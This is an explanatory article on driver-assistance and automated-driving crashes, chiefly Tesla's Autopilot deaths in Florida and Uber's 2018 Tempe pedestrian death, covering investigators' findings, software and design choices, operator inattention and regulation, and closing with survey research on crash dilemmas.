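Tesla said on 30 June that neither Autopilot nor the driver had noticed the white side of the trailer "against a brightly lit sky" (quoted in The Next Web, 2016). The sun was high and behind the car, and the witness said glare was not a problem, but a white trailer can still be hard for a camera to distinguish from a bright background. The bright sky is a much weaker explanation for the driver's failure, since he had seven seconds to notice a 16-metre trailer crossing the road.

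NHTSA's findings suggest that the sky may not have mattered much. The car's emergency braking would act only if the camera and the radar agreed, and Tesla had designed both for traffic ahead in the same lane. The camera's software classified vehicles using a large set of images of vehicles from behind, so it could not be expected to recognise the side of a trailer. The radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, but the truck was crossing the car's path.

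With cruise control on, the car could also brake for an object that the camera saw but could not recognize as a vehicle, but again only if the radar detected it too. The car's data contained no sign that it had detected the truck, either as a vehicle or as an unrecognized obstacle.

Other manufacturers' systems had the same limit. NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several suppliers, and none said that their emergency braking, up to the 2016 model year, was designed for crossing traffic. On a test track, a Model S and a Mercedes C300 avoided most rear-end crashes, but neither responded effectively to a dummy vehicle crossing in front of it. A government-sponsored research project had reported the same difficulty in 2011. A crossing vehicle is in the sensors' view so briefly that the software recognises it very late or not at all, and braking for such vehicles could also cause more false alarms.

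Tesla's account and NHTSA's can both be true. If the bright sky was the main cause, the crash was rare bad luck, but if the system was not designed for crossing traffic, owners could not rely on it to stop for a truck of any colour that crossed in front of them.

### One crash, two verdicts

NHTSA closed its investigation on 19 January 2017 without finding a defect. Autopilot and the emergency braking had performed as designed, and the design required the driver's full attention at all times. Tesla told owners so in the manual, in a user agreement and in a message that appeared whenever they switched Autosteer on. (NHTSA added that closing the case did not amount to a finding that no defect existed.)

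That reasoning covers only drivers who follow instructions. NHTSA accepted that foreseeable misuse can make a design defective, and that manufacturers have to design with inattentive drivers in mind. It called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable". It asked Tesla what misuse its engineers had considered, and learned that this included drivers who stopped paying attention or fell asleep. NHTSA decided that Tesla's safeguards dealt adequately with the risk.

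The NTSB disagreed about the safeguards. In September 2017 it said the probable causes were the truck driver's failure to yield and Brown's inattention due to "overreliance on vehicle automation". It also said Autopilot's design contributed by letting him disengage from driving for long periods and use the system in ways Tesla warned against.

The main safeguard was a sensor that registered force on the steering wheel. If it detected none for a while, the car displayed a message, then sounded a chime, then a louder one, and eventually slowed to a stop in its lane. At more than 45 miles an hour, the first message came after one to five minutes, depending on conditions. At lower speeds on a straight road, no message came. In the 37 minutes that Autopilot was on, the sensor detected Brown's hands for a total of 25 seconds. He received seven messages, six of which progressed to a chime, and each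 time he put enough force on the wheel to stop the warning and carried on.

The NTSB called this a poor way to measure attention, because driving is mostly a visual task and a driver can hold the wheel without looking at the road. It recommended that manufacturers find a better method, and mentioned that Cadillac was about to use an infrared camera to track the driver's head position.

The NTSB's other main criticism was that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot outside its operational design domain, the conditions it was designed for. Tesla's manual said that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, where vehicles join and leave by ramps and no traffic crosses. US-27A has junctions and private driveways. The car's map data showed what kind of road it was on, but Tesla used this only to limit Autopilot's speed, not to switch it off. ETSC's *US report urges better safeguards for automated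 cars following Tesla crash investigation* quotes Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, as saying that safeguards that should have prevented Brown from using the system on certain roads "were lacking".

Christopher Hart, another member of the board, added in a separate statement that few owners read the manual. Even those who did might have been confused, because US-27A is arguably a highway. He also objected to the name "Autopilot". Airline pilots know they still have a crucial job when the autopilot is on, but the public may conclude from the word that they can stop paying attention.

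The NTSB has the stronger case on the design. NHTSA was right that the system worked as intended, but it was designed for a driver who watched the road constantly, and Tesla had steering wheel data showing that this driver often had his hands off the wheel. A warning that the driver can dismiss by touching the wheel every few minutes does little to keep him watching the road.

Tesla tightened the rules in September 2016. On a fast road with no vehicle ahead, the first message now came after two minutes, and three warnings would lock the driver out of Autosteer for an hour or until he restarted the car. The shorter timer would not necessarily have helped Brown. Mays reported that changing the cruise speed reset the count, and Brown had done that 111 seconds before the crash, so the two minutes would have run out nine seconds after the crash. The lockout might well have helped, because with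 six chimes on one trip he would probably have lost Autosteer before he reached the junction. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe had adopted a much stricter rule for lane-keeping systems, which required a warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and a controlled shutdown after a minute.

### Did crashes fall by 40%?

In its closing report, NHTSA also used mileage and airbag data from Tesla to calculate that the crash rate had dropped by almost 40% after the company installed Autosteer. According to Electrek, the rate fell from 1.3 crashes per million miles to 0.8. The calculation included only crashes in which an airbag deployed.

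Quality Control Systems Corporation, a data analysis company in Maryland, asked for the underlying figures. NHTSA refused, and the company got them only after two years and a lawsuit. Its *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019) repeated the calculation and called the agency's conclusion "not well-founded". Claims Journal (2019) reported that the data were incomplete and that NHTSA had sometimes ignored them.

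Gaps in mileage records can make a crash rate appear to fall when it hasn't changed. Suppose 1,000 cars each drive 10,000 miles before the installation and 10,000 after it, with ten crashes in each period. The true rate is one crash per million miles both times. If the records lack the earlier mileage of 400 cars but include all the crashes, the earlier rate appears to be ten crashes in 6 million miles, or 1.67 per million, and the rate seems to have fallen by 40%.

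The crash rate rose by 59% among cars whose exact mileage at installation was known, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims*. This is good evidence against NHTSA's figure but weak evidence that Autosteer caused crashes, because the cars with complete records may have differed from the rest. Both calculations also covered all miles driven after installation, even those with Autopilot off, and Tesla was improving its emergency braking over the same period. NHTSA told Autocar that it was reviewing the criticism "with interest".

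After the crash, Tesla said this was the first known death in just over 130 million miles on Autopilot, against one every 94 million miles for all vehicles in the United States. One death is far too few for such a comparison, since a second the next day would have halved Tesla's figure to 65 million. Tesla also meant Autosteer for highways, while the national average covers every kind of road. In 2017 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA make manufacturers report crashes and miles driven with systems like Autopilot switched on, which would have allowed a fairer comparison.

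### Why drivers stop watching

The NTSB wrote that people are bad at monitoring automation, citing research that went back to 1993. One reason is that a reliable machine gives them very little evidence that they need to watch it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver-assistance system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles. A driver at 60 miles an hour who looks away for ten seconds covers a sixth of a mile, so he has a one in 60,000 chance of missing a dangerous mistake. He could do this 6,000 times and still have a 90% chance of never missing one. Each time nothing happens, he becomes more convinced that looking away is safe. If engineers made the mistakes ten times rarer, he would become even more convinced, but each remaining mistake would be just as dangerous when he wasn't looking.

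A General Motors study from 2012, which NHTSA used in its investigation, gives some support to this. Researchers recorded how long drivers looked away from the road with adaptive cruise control alone and with lane centring added. Most glances lasted three seconds or less in both conditions. But long glances may have been slightly more common when the lane centring was perfect than when it was imperfect.

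NHTSA took the study as evidence that a distraction as long as Brown's was unusual. Its own review of other Autopilot crashes suggests that the short glances were worrying too, since most of those crashes developed in less than three or four seconds. A driver who looks away for two seconds just as a hazard appears may have only one second left to react. Google's trained drivers took 0.84 seconds to take control even with an alert, and Brown got no alert.

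Training does not reliably keep drivers attentive. Two years later in Tempe, the trained operator of Uber's test car was not paying attention. Google's prototypes without a steering wheel did not depend on a driver's attention, but they needed software that could drive without human help.

### Delray Beach, 2019

Almost three years after Brown's death, another Tesla drove under another trailer in Florida. At 6:17 a.m. on 1 March 2019, a Model 3 was travelling at 69 miles an hour on US Highway 441 in Delray Beach, where the limit was 55. A truck pulled out of a farm's driveway without stopping fully at the stop sign and crossed in front of it. Neither the car nor its driver braked. The driver, a 50-year-old man on his usual route to work, died.

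It was still dark, just before twilight, so a bright sky could not have hidden this trailer. The emergency braking still failed, and Tesla told investigators that it had not designed the system for crossing traffic, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*. The camera did not track the truck consistently, and its readings never matched the radar's. This makes NHTSA's explanation of the first crash look more important than Tesla's, but it doesn't rule out Tesla's, because darkness is also difficult for cameras.

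The driver's behaviour is harder to explain. He had switched on Autosteer only 9.9 seconds before the impact, so he hadn't grown tired of watching it over a long drive. His licence carried a "Safe Driver" designation, and his wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot. The car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds, so the NTSB inferred that he was probably relying on the system too much. That is plausible, particularly if months of uneventful driving had left him in the habit of looking away as soon as it was on. But the steering-wheel sensor could not show where he was looking, and he could also have seen the truck late and expected the car to brake.

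By then Tesla had shortened the time before the first warning to about 25 seconds at that speed. Even the European limit of 15 seconds would have been too long to catch a driver whose attention lapses for eight seconds, though a timer can catch one who has ignored the road for minutes.

The road was also unsuitable, with 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. After Williston, the NTSB had asked Tesla and five other manufacturers to restrict their systems to the roads they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. The other five replied. Tesla sent a diagram of its new warning times but did not reply officially. In a separate investigation, Tesla argued that operational design domain limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because the driver decides where to use it. It said Autopilot was safe on undivided roads "as long as the driver remains attentive and ready to take control",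 but both Florida crashes happened because the driver was not attentive and ready.

NHTSA said it had no plans to check whether manufacturers imposed such limits, but would act if it found a defect. This time the NTSB included among the contributing causes of the crash both Tesla's failure to restrict Autopilot and NHTSA's failure to develop a way of checking for such restrictions.

### Supervised driving in 2026

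Tesla's current system does much more than Autopilot did in 2016, including handling turns and junctions in cities. It is sold as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), but it is still driver assistance and is legally distinct from the driverless taxis that Tesla also operates. Dagens PS's *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish report, says that Tesla has changed the name to Tesla Assisted Driving, which describes the driver's job more accurately.

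NHTSA has become more active. Nearly three years ago, about 2.03 million Teslas were recalled after an investigation into collisions with parked emergency vehicles. In October 2025 the agency began investigating 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, such as running red lights and changing into oncoming lanes. The reports included 14 crashes that injured 23 people, according to a Xinhua story carried by Sina Auto, *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026).

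NHTSA is separately investigating whether the system recognises when glare, dust or something else in the air has degraded its cameras' view, and whether it warns the driver. After nine crashes, one of them fatal, the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis in March 2026, covering about 3.2 million vehicles. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) connects these concerns with a crash on 13 October 2026, in which a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with the system on, which they have not confirmed. If the system was on and he was asleep, the driver monitoring failed as well as the driving.

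There is also some evidence that the software now handles crossing traffic better. On 6 October 2026 Tesla shared a video in which one of its cars stops halfway across a junction as another driver runs a stop sign. In Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026), the owner says he expected the other car to stop and would have crashed if he had been driving. A single clip chosen by the manufacturer does not show how often the system succeeds. Tesla has also begun to ship a feature that can switch the system on when a frontal collision is imminent or the driver seems distracted, which makes the software a backup for the human.

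Tesla has told European regulators that, by its own figures, cars using the system were 4.1 times less likely to crash than cars driven manually, over 100 million kilometres. The value of this comparison depends on whether the two groups drove on similar roads. In tests in Belgium and Denmark, the cars sometimes had trouble with speed limits and road signs, and one drove onto a cycle path in Copenhagen. Eight EU countries have approved the system, but an EU-wide vote on approval, due on 6 October, has been delayed until at least December.

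## Uber's test car in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday 18 March 2018, one of Uber's test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time a car with an automated driving system had killed a pedestrian. The Tesla in Florida had only been assisting its owner, but this car was doing all the driving, with a trained safety driver behind the wheel. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's records to show, almost moment by moment, how its software labelled Herzberg and predicted her path.

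The car was travelling in the right-hand of two northbound lanes at just under the 45 mile-an-hour limit. It was on its second lap of an 11-mile test loop and had been driving itself for 19 minutes. Herzberg was crossing from the median, on the car's left. The nearest crosswalk was 116 metres further on. Brick paving on the median looked like a footpath, although signs prohibited pedestrians from crossing. Street lamps lit the dry road. Arizona law required Herzberg to give way. Her blood contained enough methamphetamine to impair her judgment.

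Uber knew that people often cross roads away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to prepare operators for these encounters, but the company had not prepared its software for them.

### What the software took her for

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Why |
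| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | First detection, by radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | New to the lidar, so no tracking history; "other" objects had no goal |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | New label, so no tracking history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Same label as before; vehicles usually follow their lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Standing still, or along the left lane | Each change of label removed the tracking history |
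| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | New label, so no tracking history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Same label as before; bicycles usually follow their lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | No tracking history and no goal |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's own lane | No tracking history, but this time the software assigned a goal |

Herzberg was about 107 metres ahead of the car and 3 metres out from the median when the radar first detected her. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The software treated her as a new object of unknown type, which it labelled "other". It therefore had no earlier positions from which to work out her speed, and it predicted that she would stay where she was. It kept the label for a second, while she walked roughly a metre and a half towards the car's lane.

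When the label changed to "vehicle", the software again had no history for her and again predicted she would stand still. At 3.9 seconds she had just entered the lane next to the car's. The label had not changed since the previous reading, so the software now had a short history to use, but it treated her like any other vehicle in a lane and predicted she would travel north, parallel to the car. For the next second the label switched between "vehicle" and "other", and the prediction switched with it, but neither prediction put her in front of the car.

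The label "bicycle" was closer to the truth, but the software made the same mistakes. It predicted that the bicycle would stay still, then a tenth of a second later that the bicycle would travel up the left lane.

By 1.5 seconds before impact, Herzberg was partly in the car's lane, on the left side. The software changed her label back to "other", treated her as stationary, and planned to steer around her on the right. But she was walking to the right, into the gap the car was going to use. At 1.2 seconds the label became "bicycle" again. The software predicted for the first time that she would be fully in the car's path, but there was no longer room to steer around her. It probably made this prediction because it usually assumed that a bicycle in a lane would travel along it, whereas she was crossing it.

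The NTSB's documents differ on the software's first label for the pedestrian. In the earlier *Vehicle Automation Report*, the table begins with the radar's "vehicle", but the text gives the initial classification as "other", which may refer to the first label from the lidar. The final report gives "vehicle" in both places. The difference doesn't affect the explanation of the crash, because neither label led the software to predict that she would cross the road.

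### Three design choices

A woman pushing a bicycle across a road at night is hard to classify, and a system under development can be expected to change its label from one reading to the next. Uber's software was especially vulnerable to these changes because its predictions depended heavily on the label.

The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed. This could make sense if it had confused two objects, such as a parked van and a cyclist coming out from behind it, because the van's past positions don't help predict where the cyclist will go. But Herzberg was one object moving steadily across the road. The sensors tracked her until the crash, and her positions alone would have shown that she was walking towards the car's lane.

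The rule that "other" objects stand still made things worse. She stayed labelled "other" from 5.2 to 4.2 seconds before impact, so the software ignored a full second of movement that it could have used to estimate her speed and direction. The car was still about 80 metres away at the end of that second.

The third choice was to give pedestrians near a crosswalk the goal of crossing, and to give no goal to pedestrians elsewhere. The software could still predict from a jaywalker's speed that she would cross, if it kept detecting her and labelling her a pedestrian. It never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian, so this rule may not have affected the outcome. The NTSB says the software failed to classify her as one because she was away from a crosswalk. This suggests that location influenced the label as well as the goal, but the NTSB does not explain how.

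The loss of tracking history can't be the whole explanation. The table shows that the classification stayed "bicycle" from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact. The software therefore had up to a second of history in which she moved sideways, yet it still expected her to ride up the left lane. It apparently gave more weight to the goal that came with the label than to her actual movement. If Uber had kept the tracking history and changed nothing else, the software might have made the same prediction.

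### The second of inaction

When the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it did not brake. Uber had designed it to wait.

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or braking that built up faster than 5 metres per second cubed. The second limit is on jerk, which is higher when a driver stamps on the pedal than when they squeeze it gradually.

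In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second to avoid braking for false alarms, a delay Uber called action suppression. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator could take over during the delay, but the car did not alert her that it had begun.

If the danger remained after that second, the software checked whether braking within its two limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. It would not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe.

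On Mill Avenue, the one-second delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The software determined that it could no longer avoid Herzberg, sounded the alert and planned a gentle slowdown, which may not have started before the car hit her.

Removing either rule alone would have changed very little. Without action suppression, the software would have calculated a second earlier that it couldn't avoid the collision within its limits, and it still wouldn't have braked hard. The alert would have come 1.2 seconds before impact, which is little help to a driver who is looking down. If Uber had kept the one-second delay but let the car brake to reduce the severity of a crash, the brakes would have had 0.2 seconds to work. At the permitted jerk, they would have slowed the car by about a quarter of a mile an hour.

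### What braking could have done

How much difference would immediate braking have made? The car's recorded speeds allow a rough calculation.

At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was travelling at 43.2 miles an hour (19.3 metres a second). The speeds it recorded after that imply that it was about 22 metres from the point of impact. This analysis assumes that the brakes start from zero at that moment, that they follow the software's commands exactly, and that Herzberg is still in the way when the car arrives.

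With a jerk limit of 5 metres per second cubed, the braking takes 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 metres per second squared, and the car reaches Herzberg before then. After *t* seconds it has lost 2.5*t*² metres per second of speed and travelled 19.3*t* − 0.83*t*³ metres. It covers the 22 metres in 1.23 seconds, loses 3.8 metres per second, and hits her at just under 35 miles an hour.

After the crash, Uber raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed. At that limit, the brakes reach their maximum deceleration of 7 metres per second squared in 0.35 seconds, and the car has about 15.6 metres left to brake at that rate.

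| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact, miles an hour |
| --- | --- |
| What the car did | 39 |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 5 m/s³ | 35 |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit 20 m/s³ | 23 |
| 7 m/s² at once, with no jerk limit | 17 to 18 |

The recorded speed of 39 mph is lower than 43 mph because the car was already slowing for a right turn at the next junction. Including that slowdown in the braking calculation would reduce the 35 mph figure to about 31 and the 23 mph figure to about 22.

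Under the limits in force that night, immediate braking would have reduced the car's energy when it hit Herzberg by only about a fifth. With the later jerk limit, the car would have had little more than a third of its actual energy at impact and would have arrived about a quarter of a second later. The damage was slightly towards the passenger side, so she was already more than halfway across the front of the car, and the extra time might have let her get further out of its way.

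A correct prediction would have helped far more than harder braking. From 44.6 miles an hour, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within both of the original limits. The car was about 50 metres from the pedestrian when the software first labelled her a bicycle. If the software had predicted then that the bicycle was crossing the road, the car could have stopped in time, and action suppression would not have begun because the situation would not have counted as an emergency.

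### The Volvo brakes that Uber switched off

The car was a Volvo XC90, which came from the factory with collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Unlike the Tesla's system in Florida, Volvo's could detect pedestrians and cyclists crossing in front of the car. It worked when a person was driving but switched off whenever Uber's system took over.

Uber and Volvo gave two reasons for switching off Volvo's emergency braking. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so they were likely to interfere with each other. The brakes also had no way to prioritize commands if both systems sent them at once. These were real problems, but Uber's own emergency braking was in some respects weaker than the system it replaced. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it had increased the risk of testing.

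Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with its system on, varying the pedestrian's walking speed and angle slightly. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking at 1.4 seconds. Even with no response from the driver, the car slowed enough in 17 versions for the pedestrian to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 miles an hour.

That result is probably optimistic. Volvo was simulating its own product, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. Volvo's pedestrian braking was also designed for speeds of up to 43 miles an hour, and the car was going slightly faster than that when the braking would have started. But a physical test supports the general finding. Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tests vehicle safety, drove a standard XC90 at the Tempe car's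 speed towards a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially before hitting it.

Volvo's system had a much easier task than Uber's because it only had to determine whether something was about to be in front of the car, not plan a route through a city.

### The operator

Volvo's automatic braking was off and Uber's was held back, so avoiding the crash depended on the operator. Before setting out, she had put her phone at the bottom of the centre console. Records from a streaming service show that the phone played a television programme throughout the trip.

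A camera inside the car recorded where the operator was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the console. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of Mill Avenue, during the first lap. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. She looked down again 6 seconds before impact, and looked up about a second before it. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards.

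The operator told investigators that her phone had been in her purse and that she had been using Uber's tablet, which operators used to note anything unusual. The tablet's records show that she had not touched it in the 19 minutes before the crash.

The car's forward-facing video understates the chance that a driver who was watching the road could have stopped. In the video, Herzberg appears out of the dark only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who went to the site at the same time of night could see much further than the camera had. Police also drove the same car towards an officer in dark clothes who was holding a bicycle, and the driver saw her from 194 metres away.

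The car was coming out of a bend, where drivers tend to look along their own lane, so the NTSB accepted that even an attentive driver might not have noticed Herzberg immediately. She was in plain view once the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. A driver who braked fully within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped before reaching her. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and start to respond.

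It called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to stop checking a machine that rarely fails. She had completed this loop 73 times in self-driving mode, and months of uneventful trips may have convinced her that it was safe to break the rule. She had set up the phone before the car left the garage, so her attention had not simply drifted during a dull drive. An employer can detect and stop this kind of complacency.

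### One operator instead of two

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from behind the wheel, and the other sat beside them with a laptop and recorded anything unusual. In September and October, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat. A new tablet had made the recording simpler, and using one person per car let Uber put more cars on the road. The operator in the Tempe car began working alone on 25 October, less than five months before the crash.

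The second person could still notice hazards, although watching for them had not been part of the job. Having a colleague in the next seat also made it much harder for the operator to watch television at work. Removing the second person left the remaining operator with more to do, including occasionally looking away from the road to tap the tablet. Other companies, including Cruise, kept two people in the car, according to Fortune (2019).

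Uber could check on operators working alone, since every car had a camera pointing at the driver. But supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a bonus for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

Uber also had good reason to think phones were a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule in occasional checks. Under the disciplinary policy described in the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, Uber was to dismiss any operator who physically used a phone while operating a test car. It dismissed nine of the 18 and retrained the others. Regular checks would very likely have caught more operators, perhaps including this one.

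### Uber's safety culture

Uber's self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group, employed more than 1,000 people. It had a technical team for system safety, but no separate department for the safety of its road tests, no formal safety plan, and no manager dedicated to assessing the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations, who had no background in safety management, assessed those risks in addition to his other work.

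Uber did not enforce some of the rules it had. It required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash. The operator never took one, even after Herzberg's death, although her supervisor had gone to the scene. A police officer trained to recognise drug use examined her and found no reason to test her, and the NTSB ruled out impairment as a factor. Uber's only policy on fatigue was a February 2018 email reminding supervisors that tired operators could go home without being punished.

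Each of Uber's technical decisions relied on some other safeguard. Volvo's system and a second operator could both have served as backups, but Uber had switched off the system and removed the second operator's job. The NTSB found nobody at Uber who was responsible for the whole system. Such a person should have noticed that the only protection left was one operator's attention, and that almost nobody was checking it.

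### Cause and blame

In November 2019 the NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed to the crash by assessing risk poorly, overseeing its operators poorly and failing to deal with their complacency, and it attributed all three failures to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were where Herzberg chose to cross and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

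Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that the crash was "predictable and avoidable".

Putting the operator first is defensible, since she would probably have prevented the crash by watching the road, but the ranking understates Uber's part. People are so bad at monitoring automation that a company whose last safeguard is one person's attention can expect that safeguard to fail sooner or later, whoever it hires. The six recommendations, all addressed to organisations, reflect this better than the statement of cause does.

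Only the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, faced criminal charges. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. The Yavapai County prosecutor took over the case because the local prosecutor's office had once worked with Uber on a road safety campaign, and in March 2019 announced that there was no basis for charging the company. In August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. She initially pleaded not guilty, but in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

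A prosecutor has good reasons to treat the operator and Uber differently. A phone playing a television show is simple evidence of one person's negligence. The decisions about braking, staffing and supervision were spread among many people at Uber, and none of those decisions would have killed anybody if the operator had been watching. Still, the outcome gives companies only a weak incentive to maintain their other safeguards, because if the person in the seat carries the criminal risk, a company can cut back those safeguards without taking on much of that risk itself.

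### Arizona and the federal government

Uber needed no permit to test in Arizona. In 2015 the governor had issued an order allowing self-driving tests as long as someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct the vehicle if necessary. A second order, issued less than three weeks before the crash, required companies that tested without anybody in the car to confirm in writing that the car could reach a minimal risk condition. It added no comparable requirement for cars with an operator, so Uber did not have to submit anything.

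The governor suspended Uber's testing on 26 March 2018, eight days after the crash, but did not change the rules for other companies. When the NTSB finished its investigation 20 months later, another company could still have tested in Arizona just as Uber had. The NTSB recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing crash risk and inattentive operators, and have experts review the application before granting a permit.

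Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, responded more firmly, publishing guidance in July 2018 that officials said the Tempe crash had strongly influenced. For tests on roads with speed limits above 25 miles an hour, the state asked for either a second person in the car or extra training for a single operator. The state's testing permit was voluntary, but all six companies testing there had obtained one.

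At the federal level, NHTSA invited developers to submit assessments of their own safety practices. This was voluntary too, and NHTSA did not evaluate the assessments. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had permits to test in California. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the assessments and judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate, including how it monitored its operators. NHTSA (2020) replied by letter in March, but the assessments remained voluntary that year.

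An assessment might not have revealed that changing an object's label erased the object's history, because a company might not think to mention such a detail. It would have been much more likely to reveal the problems that were easiest to fix, which were that Uber relied on one operator and seldom checked the cameras.

### Repairs, and the end of the programme

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and closed its Tempe operation in May 2018. It carried out an internal review and hired a consultancy for an external one, then changed most of the things that had gone wrong:

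| | March 2018 | December 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When a label changes | Tracking history discarded | Tracking history kept |
| Pedestrian away from a crosswalk | No goal | Crossing the road is a possible goal |
| In an emergency | Braking held back for one second | No delay |
| Unavoidable collision | No hard braking | Hard braking to reduce the impact |
| Jerk limit | 5 m/s³ | 20 m/s³ |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off | On |
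| People in the car | One | Two |
| Operator's attention | Rare checks of recordings | Camera sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor |
| Top speed in testing | 45 miles an hour | 25 miles an hour |

To keep Volvo's system on, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should control the brakes when both sent commands. These two problems, which had justified switching Volvo's system off, took at most nine months to solve.

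Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version of its software from September 2018. The new software labelled Herzberg a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross. It would have started to brake more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided her.

The simulation is good evidence that Uber had fixed this failure. It is much weaker evidence of how the software would handle other unfamiliar situations, because the engineers knew exactly what the car would meet. The September version also included other changes, so the simulation doesn't show which of them mattered. Better perception must have been one, since the old software had never labelled her a pedestrian.

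Uber also reported that removing action suppression had not led to more braking for false alarms. That result came from driving at 25 miles an hour on a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, where it resumed testing on 20 December 2018. At 45 miles an hour, a car has much less time to confirm a hazard before it has to brake hard. It must decide whether to brake while the object is further away and the sensor readings are poorer, so false alarms could well have returned at that speed.

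Uber never tested this in a commercial service. It expected to take four to five years to set up a full safety management system, with formal procedures for finding and controlling risks across the division. In December 2020, less than two years after testing resumed, it sold the division to Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and invested $400 million in the company.

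## The Moral Machine and the choice of whom to hit

Engineers worried about cars that failed to recognise a person in the road, but many other people worried about a car that recognised everyone and still could not avoid hitting someone. Suppose a driverless car cannot stop in time. If it stays on course, it will hit one group of people. If it swerves, it will hit another group, or crash and kill its own passenger. Philosophers call this a version of the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one.

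A human driver who must suddenly choose whom to hit has no time to reason, and few people would blame them for a bad reflex, but a programmer has months to think about what the car should do.

### The car people praise and the car they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) put such choices to Americans in six online surveys. Their paper, *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, appeared in the journal *Science* in 2016. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small tasks, and gave each of them 25 cents.

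In the first survey, of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second survey, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save one pedestrian, and it rose with the number of people it would save. Most people in a third survey still approved of the sacrifice when they imagined a family member in the car with them, though less strongly.

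Their answers changed when they were asked about buying a car. The median likelihood of buying one that minimised deaths was 19 out of 100, against 50 for one that would protect its passengers even if it killed 10 or 20 pedestrians. In another survey, participants divided 100 points among several kinds of software. The kind that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in the participants' own cars.

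This is a social dilemma because everyone would be safer if all cars minimised deaths, but each buyer would rather leave that to other people's cars. A law could resolve it by requiring all cars to minimise deaths, much as some laws require vaccination, but the participants disliked that too. Their median likelihood of buying a driverless car fell from 59 without such a law to 21 with it.

Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a law might therefore cause more deaths than it prevented. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose human drivers kill 1,000 people a year, driverless cars that protect their passengers would kill 100, and driverless cars that minimise deaths would kill 95. If a law requiring cars to minimise deaths delays the switch from human drivers by one year, 900 more people die that year. The law then saves five lives a year, so it takes 180 years to make up for the delay.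 This result depends on the dilemmas being rare, which keeps the annual saving small.

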